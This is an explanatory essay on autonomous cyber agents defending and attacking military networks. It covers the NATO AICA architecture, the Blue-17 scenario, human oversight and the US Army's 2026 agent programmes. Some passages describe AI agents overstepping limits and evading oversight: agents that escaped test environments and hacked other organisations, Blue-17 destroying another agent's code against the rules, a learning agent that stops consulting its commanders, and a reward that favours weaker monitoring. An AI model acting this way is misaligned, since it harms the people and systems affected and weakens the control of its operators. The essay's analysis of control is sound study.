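# Autonomous software agents in the fight over military networks: worms, viruses and cyber bots as defenders and attackers

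## What is fought over and what the software agents are

An autonomous cyber agent is a program that observes a computer network, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one. Armed forces are interested in using such programs to defend the networks that carry their own reports and orders, and to disrupt enemy networks. This interest is older than most of the technology. In 1990 the US Army was looking for a contractor to study computer viruses as a weapon against military radio networks. Thirty years later, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army asks Perspecta Labs for autonomous cyber defenses to tactical networks* (2020), the Army gave the firm Perspecta Labs a five-year, $14.5 million contract for software to hold off a similar threat, "adaptive autonomous cyber attackers at machine speed". Machine speed means detecting, deciding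 and acting faster than people can follow step by step.

Software agents defend and attack a military force's information infrastructure, or infostructure. This consists of the computers, radios, links, software and data through which the force gathers, shares and uses information.

### From a sensor to a map, and back

Suppose a ground radar picks up a column of vehicles moving towards a river crossing. The radar's computer turns the echo into a short message that gives position, speed, heading, time and probable type. A radio encrypts the message and sends it to a relay, which passes it to a server at brigade headquarters. There, fusion software, which merges reports from several sensors, has to determine whether this is the column that a drone reported four minutes ago or a second one. It also has to check whether the column matches the positions that friendly vehicles report. An error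 at this stage makes one column appear as two, or a friendly company appear as an enemy one. The server then stores the result in a database, and a symbol appears on the commander's map.

Real systems combine many kinds of data. For example, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in its *product applications* column that General Dynamics set out to merge radar, missile-warning and laser-warning data into one tactical picture for helicopter pilots, intelligence analysts and platoon commanders. All these users want situational awareness, which means knowing where friendly and enemy forces are, what they are doing and what is likely to happen next.

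Now the commander decides to hold the crossing with one company. The staff type an order, the software addresses it and attaches proof of who sent it, and the radio network carries it to the company's terminal, which returns an acknowledgement. Over the next half hour, the company's position reports show on the map whether it is moving. Command and control consists of deciding what forces should do, passing on the orders and checking that they are carried out. The order travels over many of the same radios and servers as the earlier report, so an intruder on one well-placed server may be able to interfere with both the reports to the commander and the orders to the company.

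In the 1990s and 2000s American planners built a doctrine on this traffic, network-centric warfare, which holds that a force fights better when its sensors, commanders and units share information quickly and widely. *Toward Using Intelligent Agents to Detect, Assess, and Counter Cyberattacks* is a 2005 paper by Stytz, Lichtblau and Banks from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. It points out that the information has to be both timely and correct, a condition the doctrine's advocates generally left unstated. It also concludes that the more a force gains from its network, the more an enemy gains from attacking it.

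### Three kinds of harm

A failed link deprives its users of timely information. A jammer, a cut cable, a server overloaded with junk traffic or a bomb may cause the failure. Time's *Onward Cyber Soldiers* recounts that on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, American stealth aircraft used precision-guided munitions to knock out Iraq's communications network and the electrical power in Baghdad. The staff who rely on a failed link usually know they are missing information, because the screen goes blank or the symbols on it stop moving. They fall back on another radio, a messenger or the last orders they had, but they lose time and perhaps the battle.

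Stealing data from a network lets the enemy see the same map as the network's users, but the information stays timely and correct. US doctrine of the late 2000s, which the National Academies' *A Military Perspective on Cyberattack* sets out, sharply distinguishes computer network attack from computer network exploitation. Attack means using networks to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or the machines that hold it, while exploitation means using them to gather data. The two conflict because a force that has broken into an enemy's channel must choose between shutting it down and listening to it. Intelligence and operations officers have argued over that choice since long before there were computers.

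The remaining harm is data that is false but trusted. If an intruder changes a record in the brigade's database, the column may appear ten kilometres north of its true position, or not at all. The Stuxnet worm did something similar in Iran, showing plant operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. None of the four verbs in the doctrinal definition refers to falsehood, but the National Academies chapter treats planting false information in an adversary's database as a cyberattack.

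Why should this be worse than a blank screen? A small calculation helps, with invented numbers. The enemy may come over a northern or a southern crossing. A commander with no information splits the force and loses four vehicles whichever way the enemy comes. With a true report the commander masses at the right crossing and loses one. With a false report that the commander believes, the force masses at the wrong crossing and loses ten. If a fraction *q* of reports is false, a commander who always believes them loses on average

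(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 10 = 1 + 9*q*

vehicles, which is less than four as long as *q* is below one third. So a network that carries a false report one time in four is still, on average, better than no network. The trouble is that an enemy does not hand out falsehoods at random. An intruder can leave ninety-nine reports alone, let the staff learn to rely on them, and alter the hundredth, on the day of the crossing. On that day the commander loses ten vehicles, and would have lost four with the screen switched off. There is also a cost afterwards. Once the staff find one false record they have reason to doubt the true ones, and the intruder need not do anything more.

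The blank screen also leaves the commander free to choose what to do, even if he chooses badly. American doctrine defines military deception as an attempt to get the other side's decision makers to take, or not take, particular actions, which goes beyond confusing them.

False data is not always the worst harm. A blank screen during an air raid can also do serious damage. To plant a convincing record, the intruder has to know how the database is organised and what the commander would believe, and even then a second sensor may contradict the record within minutes. The record can also mislead the intruder's own side. The National Academies describe a case in which one part of a force plants false information in a database and another part, spying on the same database, reports it back as genuine.

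### Viruses, worms, bots and agents

Four words for the software recur in this subject, and writers use them loosely.

A virus is code that copies itself by attaching to other programs or files. In the standard account, given in *Computer Flu Blues* (Slayden, 1989), the code becomes part of the infected program, runs whenever that program runs, and then tries to infect all the others. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without needing a host program. A bot is a program that acts automatically on a machine, often as one of many under common direction. A cyber agent is software that observes a network, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. A single program can fit more than one of these terms, because "virus" and "worm" describe how code spreads, "agent" describes how it decides, and "bot" mostly describes who directs it.

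A network administrator might write a dozen-line script that blocks any address that fails to log in five times within a minute. The script runs day and night without anyone's approval, so it is a bot in the plain sense. Autonomous, here, means able to choose and take actions after launch without a person approving each one. The script takes actions, but it has only one condition and one response, and the administrator made the only real choice when writing it. If the failed logins come from a headquarters whose staff have mistyped a new password, the script will cut off the headquarters. It cannot weigh the failed logins against the loss of the headquarters' connection, because nothing in it represents what the network is for.

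A worm with fixed rules, such as the Slammer worm of 2003, acts without human approval and may be impossible to stop once released. Yet it makes hardly more choices than the script does. Each copy of Slammer sent itself to one random address after another and did little else. Such a worm follows a procedure but has no goal by which to compare courses of action, so it would keep spreading even if the war had ended.

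A cyber agent in the full sense can plan. For example, its operators might tell it to keep the link open between a brigade's headquarters and its artillery. If it notices odd traffic from one server, it can isolate the server, reroute the traffic, restore the machine from a clean copy, or wait and watch. It estimates how each option would affect the link, picks one, checks the result, and changes course if the estimate was wrong. Such an agent need not copy itself and can stay on one machine for as long as it runs.

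Self-copying and autonomy are therefore separate properties. Slammer copied itself but had almost no autonomy, while the brigade's planning agent is autonomous but does not copy itself. A program could have both properties, and the blocking script has little or none of either. Even specialists have confused the two. Stytz and colleagues write that "intelligent agents (computer viruses, worms, etc.)" carry out most cyber attacks, and conclude that the defence needs agents too. The conclusion may well be right, since even a simple program can act faster than a person. But the argument supports it only on grounds of speed. A worm that follows a fixed rule is no evidence that the attacker's software can reason, or that the defender's software needs to.

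The line between a defensive agent and a worm is thin when the agent moves between hosts. The defenders that Stytz and colleagues have in mind would move from host to host, checking each for weaknesses and signs of attack, because stationing one permanently at every point would be impractical. If such an agent leaves its old copy in place when it moves, instead of deleting it, it is by definition a worm, even if its purpose is defensive. Some researchers have wanted defenders that copy themselves. *Front-End Anti-Viral Detection Mechanism Using Replicating/Self-Replicating Software*, a study in the US defence department's technical archive, set out to examine self-replicating software as a security product for personal computers and minicomputers. Self-spreading code released to remove or block hostile code is now called a counter-worm.

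### How much a person decides

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, the agent proposes to isolate the server, and an officer clicks yes or no. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The human is out of the loop when nobody is watching or nobody could intervene in time. By the definition above, an agent is autonomous in the last two cases but not in the first, even if the software is identical in all three, because autonomy in this sense depends as much on how much control the operators keep as on the program itself.

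Autonomy is also a property of particular actions. A sensible commander might let an agent block an outside address without asking, require an officer to watch while it reroutes traffic, and insist on approval before it disconnects a headquarters. Calling the whole agent "autonomous" or "supervised" hides these differences, and writers in the field are not careful about them. Stytz and colleagues call for "semi-autonomous" agents in their introduction, and a page later for sensors that are autonomous "or nearly so", which follow a set of action policies while people monitor the event and the response. That sounds like a human on the loop, though they do not use the phrase.

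Being on the loop is the least stable of these conditions, because it can lapse without anyone deciding that it should. An officer who watches an agent take three actions an hour can overrule it, but if the agent speeds up to fifty actions a second, the officer can intervene only after it has acted. Oversight also lapses if the link to the agent goes down. This matters most for an agent inside an enemy's network, where its owners depend on recall, an order that makes a released agent stop or delete itself. If the agent cannot receive that order, nobody is on the loop, even if the plan required someone to be.

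### Where the idea came from

The Army's 1990 request appeared as topic A90-217 on page 45 of the Department of Defense's *Program Solicitation 90.2* (1990), a booklet of research topics for small firms issued on 1 May. The topic concerns computer viruses as an electronic countermeasure, the military term for jamming and deceiving an enemy's radars and radios. The Army wanted to know whether someone could introduce a virus into a military communications network from a distance, mainly by radio, and what the virus would do there. It had in mind the traditional effects of disruption, denial and deception of data, as well as effects on the machines' programs and memory. A first phase would study feasibility, and a second would end in a demonstration.

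Virus Bulletin (1990), a British journal for anti-virus specialists, quoted the Army's request at length in its June issue, after an Army computer security specialist named Jim Vavrina had posted it to an online discussion group. Vavrina wrote that he and his colleagues were surprised that the Army had turned to private firms instead of using its own experts. The journal's editor thought the Pentagon was either slow and rather casual about viruses or spreading disinformation to hide how much it was already doing. Time's *Grapevine* (1990) reported the story later that month and described a half-million-dollar contract. But first-phase awards in the programme were at most $50,000 each, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* (1990), and half a million would make sense only for the larger second phase, which a firm could reach only by doing well in the first.

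The Department of Defense's *FY 1990 SBIR Solicitation Phase I Award Abstracts* list 272 Army awards, including one to SPARTA Inc. of Laguna Hills, California, under topic A90-217, on viruses as a weapon. SPARTA said it had spent five years applying the military's methods for attacking command systems to network security testing, and now proposed to work in the reverse direction. Earlier in the same year's programme, it had won another award to study how to keep viruses out of the computers inside weapons. The abstract on viruses as a weapon describes work still to be done and contains no results, so it is evidence of official interest but not of a working weapon.

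The Army was thinking of the virus as a better jammer, but the topic description doesn't mention an important difference. A jammer stops when its operator switches it off, whereas a virus keeps copying itself in a network that its sender may no longer be able to reach. A worm had already done this by 1990. Virus Bulletin reported that in the same month as the solicitation, a federal judge sentenced Robert Morris to probation and a fine for releasing the worm that had spread across the Internet. Estimates of the worm's cost ran from $200,000, the figure most informed observers accepted, to $96 million.

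The broader idea that armies fight over information itself got its name three years later, in 1993, when John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt published "Cyberwar Is Coming!" in the journal *Comparative Strategy*. Both were analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. An excerpt circulated afterwards as Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1995), *Cyberwar and Netwar*. By cyberwar they meant military operations that depend on information. A force would learn as much as possible about the enemy and disrupt the systems the enemy uses to know where its own forces are and what they can do. A small force that is better informed might then beat a larger one. Viruses were a minor part of this argument, and software that decides for itself was not its subject. But it gave a reason to want such software, since a force that wins by knowing more has to protect its own infostructure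 from corruption and would like to corrupt the other side's.

### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to build. Advocates of autonomous defence argue that agents must defend military networks because attacks move too fast, and reach too many machines at once, for people to respond. Advocates of autonomous attack argue that code inside an enemy's network must find its own way to the target because it will often be out of contact with its operators. Sceptics expect neither to change much in war because they think cyber attacks seldom produce the intended effect on command, and that a bomb or a jammer does so more dependably. Advocates of restraint argue that nobody can yet control such agents well enough to release them.

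## The case for autonomous defenders

The most detailed argument for autonomous defence comes from IST-152, a NATO research group chaired by Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, which worked from 2016 to 2019 with scientists from 11 countries. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) argue that military platforms will need a defensive program that runs on board and can work alone. The report, a major revision of one from 2018, also gives a reference architecture, which is a plan of the parts such a program needs and what passes between them.

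### From a cut link to a lone defender

The argument concerns a single platform, such as a vehicle, a ship or a drone, with one or more computers on board. It assumes that hostile code will sometimes get in. Kott and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which found that nearly all the major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had mission-critical weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The finding meant that planners could not count on keeping every intruder out, although a weakness is not itself an intrusion.

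The next premise is that a military vehicle may not be able to rely on a radio link for its cyber defence. A large organisation usually defends its computers from a central office, where analysts check data from sensors on each machine for signs of attack and repair the machine remotely. A vehicle near the front may have no link for this if the enemy is jamming it or the vehicle is keeping radio silence to avoid being found. Even a working link may be unsafe to use, because an enemy who watches the traffic can learn that a defender is there.

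Kott and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect a crew in combat to have the skill or time to hunt for malware (hostile software), and a drone has no crew. So the defender has to be a program on the platform that can act without help.

They do not claim that this is safe. The agent may have to delete or quarantine software, which could break the computer it protects or destroy important data. They argue that one has to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. They also set aside the older objections to benevolent viruses, on the grounds that their agent would copy itself only between authorised friendly machines and only under exceptional conditions.

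The case for autonomous defenders depends mostly on the vehicle losing contact with its central team. If the vehicle can reach that team, it hardly matters that the crew are not specialists. Even a vehicle that regains contact only every ten minutes could get help in time against malware that needs an hour to do its damage. The case therefore holds only if the vehicle is isolated for a long time or the malware acts fast. Jamming may also cut the malware off from its own operators. In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019) forecast that enemies would use malware that finds its own targets and devises its own attacks. Such malware could keep working under jamming.

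Other reasons for autonomous defence apply even to a headquarters with perfect communications. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army*, calls reliance on human defenders "untenable" in the long run, partly because there will be too many devices to protect and partly because battles between robots will move too fast. He thinks a brigade fighting in a large city can reasonably expect a million connected devices per square kilometre, including those of the enemy and civilians.

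A short script that reinstalled the radio's software at the first sign of trouble would meet the requirements so far, since it would run on board and work alone. But an enemy who knew about the script could keep the radio out of action by repeatedly setting off the alarm. Kott and colleagues want an agent that weighs the harm of a response against the harm of the attack and learns as the malware changes. Such an agent might recognize the trick.

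### Inside the agent

The architecture's five main functions are sensing and identifying the state of the network, planning and selecting an action, carrying it out, collaborating with others, and learning. Kott and colleagues show what most of these are for with the example of an attack on a parked vehicle.

The malware arrives on maintenance equipment and moves into the computer that controls the vehicle's movement. Once the mechanics have unplugged their equipment, the malware probes the other computers on board, looking for the battle management system, which handles the vehicle's tasks and the positions of friends and enemies. An agent on the infected computer detects the probe as outgoing traffic. To interpret this traffic, the agent compares the system's current state with stored patterns of its healthy and damaged states. The probe fits no expected activity, so the agent classes it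 as a problem and begins planning.

To plan, the agent searches its repertoire for actions that would improve the system's current state. It might study a suspect program in isolation, check the files for changes, or set out a fake password file that raises an alarm when something opens it. In a separate step, the agent ranks the candidate plans by the resources they require, delay and risk, removes any that its goals or the equipment rule out, and adds precautions. It then carries out the plan and checks whether each action took place and whether the system changed as intended. If an action took place but had no effect, the agent revises the plan.

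In the example, the agent prompts diagnostics on its own computer and alerts the agents on the others. The malware still breaks into the battle management system and changes a configuration file. The agent there detects the change because no maintenance was scheduled. By the time the malware tries the radio system, the agent on the radio has received warnings about two other computers and blocks any change that lacks special authorisation, so the malware fails to take over a radio channel. The agents isolate their systems and start recovery, and the maintenance team finds the malware. The example illustrates collaboration well but gives little support to the premises, since the vehicle is parked, its link to headquarters works and people finish the work.

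Learning is the least settled part. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a list of past episodes, each a sequence of actions with a score for the outcome. If the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and is considering actions 6 and 52, and a past episode with those four actions in that order scored 0.83, it predicts 0.83 for the plan. To produce the scores, experts could rate how strongly each kind of observation points to an enemy, with the sum of the ratings counted as negative. Kott and colleagues concede that this scoring method is "not really workable", and leave open what to do when no past episode matches exactly. In another version, a neural network trained on past episodes estimates the value of each possible next action, and the agent takes the one with the highest value.

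A lot then depends on what the score rewards. One appendix to the report describes a deliberately simple agent, AGENTX, which manages decoy servers in a cloud network. Its reward is

R = *a* × (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + *b* × (resources freed ÷ total resources) + *c* × (justified calls for help ÷ false calls for help),

where *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each term. The count of attacks on real servers includes only those that the intrusion detectors notice. With eight attacks on decoys and four on real servers, the first ratio is 2. If the detectors miss two of the four, the ratio rises to 4, so the agent earns a higher reward on a network that is less well watched.

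### Twenty-eight seconds on one device

Another appendix follows an agent called Blue-17 through 28 seconds on a friendly device, such as an Android phone. Blue-19 and Blue-23 protect neighbouring devices, and a command node directs all three when it can reach them. The enemy's malware is called Red-35. Kott and his co-authors invented the times to show the order of events, not the speed of any real system.

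Blue-17 starts by watching traffic and reading logs. At 0.1 seconds Red-35 gets onto the device unnoticed. At 0.2 seconds Red-35 begins to operate, and Blue-17 detects something suspicious. At 0.22 seconds Blue-17 sends the command node an encrypted request for instructions, split into small pieces that look like ordinary traffic and travel by different routes. No answer comes, because the enemy is disrupting communications. At 3 seconds Blue-17 sends a request to its neighbours, which receive it at 5 seconds. Blue-23's reply is slow to arrive, so at 10 seconds Blue-17 stops waiting and chooses a course of action by itself.

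At 12 seconds Blue-17 diverts Red-35 and its communications into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can observe the malware. It doesn't delete Red-35 because it has too little confidence in its own detection. At 23 seconds Blue-23's reply finally arrives, but the digital signature that should prove who sent it is invalid, so Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has compromised Blue-23. At 28 seconds it quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code, and 0.3 seconds later it puts a fresh copy of itself on Blue-23's device.

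Red-35 operates freely for nearly 12 seconds, and Blue-17 spends almost ten of them waiting for answers before it acts, even though the scenario was written to show an agent working alone. Kott and colleagues still want the agent to keep asking. They warn that a learning agent might find that its requests to the command node are usually fruitless and stop making them.

The last five seconds are more troubling. An invalid signature is a good reason to ignore a message, but it is weak evidence that the apparent sender has turned hostile. Interference could have damaged the message, or the enemy could have sent it in Blue-23's name. If defenders destroy each other over bad signatures, an enemy could eliminate them with a few forged replies, without infecting any of them. Blue-17's final step also breaks a rule in the main part of the report, that an agent may take destructive actions only on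 the computer where it resides. And since Blue-23's device accepts the replacement because it trusts Blue-17's credentials, an enemy who captured Blue-17 might also be able to replace Blue-23.

The scenario also assumes that Blue-17 was right about Red-35. A false alarm could lead an agent to block a legitimate message that the mission depends on, and Kott and colleagues treat a low false-alarm rate as critical.

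### One agent or many

The group leaves open how to divide the work among programs. In a society of specialised agents, one senses, another plans and another acts, so they form a complete defender only when they work together. If the enemy disables the planner, the defence is interrupted unless another agent can take over planning and recover the planner's data. The specialists also have to exchange a lot of data, which may reveal their presence.

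A swarm of complete agents doesn't depend on a chain of specialized agents, because every member can perform every function. But it is hard to get one coherent response from many separate decisions. For example, two agents that suspect each other might cut off each other's machines. Kott and colleagues ask how a swarm's collective intelligence would emerge, and whether a swarm would be easier to detect than the alternatives.

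A single self-sufficient agent guards its own system and contacts others only when that is useful and possible. Blue-17 is roughly this kind of agent. The design best fits the premise that the link is broken, since the agent can do its whole job alone. But it has to carry every function on one device, and if the malware finds and disables it, nothing on that device can take its place.

Cooperating agents also need a way to reach decisions. A master agent can direct simple clients, but the whole defence then depends on the master. Agents that negotiate as equals can keep protecting part of the system after the enemy splits them up, but their coordination is more complicated. Kott and colleagues recommend no particular design and say the choice may depend on the system's layout, secrecy and computing power, and on the cost of the agents.

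### Twelve challenges and a date

Théron and Kott sort the unsolved technical problems into twelve challenges, apart from the ethical, social and legal ones.

| Area | Challenge | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Reference architecture | A specification that goes beyond the preliminary stage |
| Engineering | Engineering and certification | Agents that fit military engineering rules and can pass certification |
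| Engineering | Testing and simulation | Trials at the scale of the networks to be defended |
| Engineering | Implementation and compatibility | Agents that fit the host's memory and processor, and that its security software does not stop |
| Engineering | Self-engineering and self-assurance | Agents that adapt their own code and rules to new conditions |
| Decisions | Models of cyber battle | Formal descriptions of the systems, the stakes and both sides' moves |
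| Decisions | Individual decisions | Choices that win the whole fight and not just the next move |
| Decisions | Collective decisions | Swarms that share information and divide up tasks |
| Decisions | Learning, loading and sizing | Useful knowledge that fits on a small device |
| Decisions | Cooperation with outsiders | Secure exchanges with command systems and people |
| Resilience | Stealth and resilience | Agents that survive as the malware's first target |
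| Resilience | Friend or foe | A way to tell whether an unknown agent is trustworthy |

Some of these conflict with each other. Certification means that officials test a program and approve it for use, but if the agent then rewrites its own code in the field, the program on the vehicle is no longer the one they approved. The group's fallback for learning, a small, preloaded store of knowledge, creates a similar conflict. It makes the agent easier to fit on a device and easier to test, but less able to cope with malware that nobody had seen when the vehicle left base.

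Théron and Kott give most space to individual decisions. They object that machine learning, including reinforcement learning, reduces a decision to a single response, while an enemy plans several moves and expects a reply to each. A response that stops the current move may provoke a worse one. The objection is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, which is designed to value an action by both its immediate and later consequences. But they are right that a defender must consider what the enemy will do next.

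They report the group's view that such agents would not be available for daily military use for another 10 to 15 years, or until 2029 to 2034, counting from 2019. The roadmap in the group's report is a little more optimistic, with prototypes after eight or nine years. The first phase, of about two years, would produce an agent that can plan repairs, and the developers would compare its plans with those of experienced human defenders. About three more years would produce an agent that recovers within a few attempts after the malware changes its methods. A last phase of three or four years would produce agents that work together on problems none of them could solve alone.

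Kott thought in 2018 that the task was beyond the AI of the time. The agent would have to learn quickly from a handful of examples, some planted by the enemy, on a small processor with little electrical power. Successful AI systems used large data centres, which a vehicle cannot reach when its communications are jammed.

### The US Army's agents in 2026

In April 2026 Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, told reporters, speaking of AI and AI agents in general, that what his staff had thought was 12 to 18 months away "has arrived today", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). He added that the Army was only beginning to work out how to defend its own AI. Army leaders now justify these agents mostly by speed. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks on its headquarters staff, said that the Army defends its network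 at human speed while its adversaries act at machine speed, according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*.

In the same month, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of eight to ten soldiers and civilians under a lieutenant colonel, to build and train agents. Eubank revealed the task force in August, soon after several AI companies disclosed that their own agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) reports that the task force created and trained agents in about 45 days, and that 17 "agentic mission elements", along with others for network protection, were searching the Defense Department's network every day. The command avoids the largest commercial models, partly because they are expensive to run.

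Each agent has the job of a human specialist, such as a data engineer or a host analyst (who examines individual machines for signs of intrusion). Like a soldier, it has a job qualification record. In *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), a report by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Eubank says the agent trains, goes on a mission while a human watches, and trains again when it makes a mistake.

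On 12 October Eubank told an Army conference in Washington that the command had gone on to plan an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. Such teams defend networks against intruders and normally consist of people. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the agents started in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and moved over time to the Army's part of the defence network. Eubank said none had "strayed" so far.

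He also said that all of this work has a human in the loop, but MeriTalk (2026) reports only that each team of agents checks in with a human team daily and that people check its work. Agents can do a great deal between daily checks. Perhaps they are allowed to search and report by themselves but need approval to change anything. In August Eubank had described people as both "in and on the loop", which is probably more accurate. A governance board decides which tasks agents may do unsupervised.

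Officials report that agents save time. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports Eubank's statement that an agent could finish in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* (MeriTalk) reports that Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Both men were describing their own programmes, and neither figure comes with an error rate. If the figures hold up, they support Kott's point that there are too few people for the work, but they add little support to the argument from isolation. NimbusAI, for example, which *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) presents as a way for one analyst to do the work of many,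 runs on the Army's central platform for network data, so a vehicle that has lost its link could not use it.

### Detecting and responding

The Army's best-known figure for automated detection comes from Panoptic Junction, a monitoring system that covers roughly the sensing part of the NATO design. It combines an analysis of how a network is built with intelligence about threats to find the weakest points, then directs monitoring tools to watch them. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an article by the command's own chief of public affairs, reports an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity during the prototype phase. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) repeated the figure when the Army moved the system into a 12-month production pilot. In October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA.

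None of these accounts describes the attacks in the test or gives the rate of false alarms, and without that rate the figure is little help in judging whether the Army could safely let an agent act on the alerts. In an invented example, a network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a system detects 87 of those. If it also flags 1% of the harmless events, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. An agent that blocked a connection at every alert would block mostly harmless ones and disrupt the network it was meant to defend. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there are about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the alerts are real.

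Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to add the response. It grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the exercise, in which Pugh's staff asked 14 technology companies how the Army should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* lists the three projects that followed: Griffin, an extension of Panoptic Junction that adds responses and decoys, and agents that test the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

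The Army published its request in late August and left it open for a week. It received 108 proposals, narrowed them to 10 and chose two. It wants a central decision-making component, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, that can take defensive actions such as changing firewall settings and patching vulnerable software. According to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*, the node must distinguish real threats from false alarms and automatically record what it does. Operators must also have an undo function and a master kill switch. However, undoing a firewall rule restores the connection but doesn't stop an order the rule held up from arriving late, and a kill switch works only while the operator can reach the agent.

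Pugh expected to announce the awards on 16 October. The winners were Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services firm. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* puts their combined award for the pilot at $2.6 million, much less than the $14.5 million that Perspecta Labs received in 2020 to defend tactical networks, where links are most likely to fail. Griffin starts on the Army's part of the main defence network, and a central node cannot help a vehicle that has lost contact with it.

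The Army has not yet decided which actions the agents may take. Pugh describes agents responding within limits that a human operator sets, or together with the operator. Eubank expects the main question to be "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

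## The case for autonomous attackers

The main reason for wanting attack software to choose its own actions is that it has to work alone from the start inside an enemy's network. Any link to its owners runs through equipment that the enemy controls and may be watching. A defensive agent also has to work alone if the enemy cuts its link. Advocates also argue that military command is a small target whose disruption has large effects, that there is little time in which an attack would be useful, and that skilled operators are scarce.

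### Command as a target

Suppose a brigade's staff order a company to hold a river crossing, and an attack on the brigade's servers delays the order by half an hour. In that time, an enemy column moving at 20 kilometres an hour gets ten kilometres closer. The company may reach the crossing too late, even though the attacker has not damaged any vehicles. A brigade has thousands of soldiers but passes most of its orders through a few servers and relays, so disrupting those can take far fewer resources than fighting the soldiers.

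Arquilla, who helped name cyberwar in 1993, built his later work on this point. In *Bitskrieg*, Arquilla (2021) expects battles between advanced forces to be extremely fast, with AI-enabled weapons striking together in networked swarms. If viruses or worms slow a force's reactions in such a battle, the enemy can outmanoeuvre and defeat it quickly. The title plays on Blitzkrieg, the German method of 1939 to 1941 that combined tanks and aircraft to make fast armoured breakthroughs. Arquilla thinks that armed forces have so far only added the new tools to older practices. He also considers election meddling, criminal hacking and even attacks on power grids minor dangers compared with losing secure military communications.

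He wants armed forces to prepare for such operations, but he gives equal weight to protecting his own side by using strong encryption and moving data continually between stores. He also calls for arms control. Inspectors can't count software as they count missiles, so he proposes rules on behaviour, like those in the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

Chinese military writers have a similar view of the target. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND drew on Chinese-language texts to explain how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinks about modern war. In these texts, war is a contest between "operational systems", each made up of command, reconnaissance, firepower and other parts, and the networks that join them. A force wins by stopping the opponent's system from working as a whole, which may take much less destruction than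 wearing down its units one by one. The targets include the system's flow of information, its command and reconnaissance functions, the nodes that connect them, and the timing of its cycle of finding a target, striking it and checking the result.

*The Science of Military Strategy* (2013), a book from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, points out that spying on a network and attacking it rely on much the same techniques, so a force that has broken in to watch can switch to attack when its commander decides. That makes it worthwhile to break in during peacetime. American doctrine recognises the same overlap but treats the two activities as separate and often in conflict.

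All this explains why an armed force would attack command, but not yet why the attacking software should make its own choices, since a missile or a jammer can also delay an order. The Chinese texts are evidence of what planners want to hit, but not of software that can reach those targets on its own.

### Why the software would have to act alone

Many command networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. An intelligence officer or a careless technician may carry code across the gap on a drive or other equipment. After that, the code's operators receive no reports from it and can send it no instructions. Where a channel does exist, each message may expose the intrusion.

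A program with fixed rules can work in an isolated network if its developers know the network well enough. The makers of Stuxnet knew which industrial controllers the Iranian plant used, and the worm checked for that equipment before doing any damage. So isolation makes autonomy necessary only when the attacker also lacks knowledge of the target. A mobile headquarters that rearranges its computers at every move is much harder to describe in advance than a fixed plant. An agent that could explore the network, work out which machine handles orders and choose a route to it would make up for the missing intelligence. But its owners would have little basis for predicting what it would find or do.

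Time is the other constraint. An attack might need 40 decisions to reach the right server, over a channel that opens briefly every six hours. If a person has to approve each decision, the attack takes 240 hours, or ten days, which is too slow to use against a column that will reach the crossing this afternoon. An agent that decides for itself might need an hour.

The usual answer is to break in long before the battle and wait, so that only the last step is urgent. The attacker then risks losing access before it is useful, because the enemy may update the software, change the passwords or replace the machine.

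One argument for autonomous attackers is that human operators are scarce. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported around 2020 that US Cyber Command had fewer than 7,000 experts for a vast number of systems. Agents can already do much of the work of an intrusion. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a likely Chinese state-sponsored group. AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical operations, against about 30 targets. If people do only the remaining 10 to 20%, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions.

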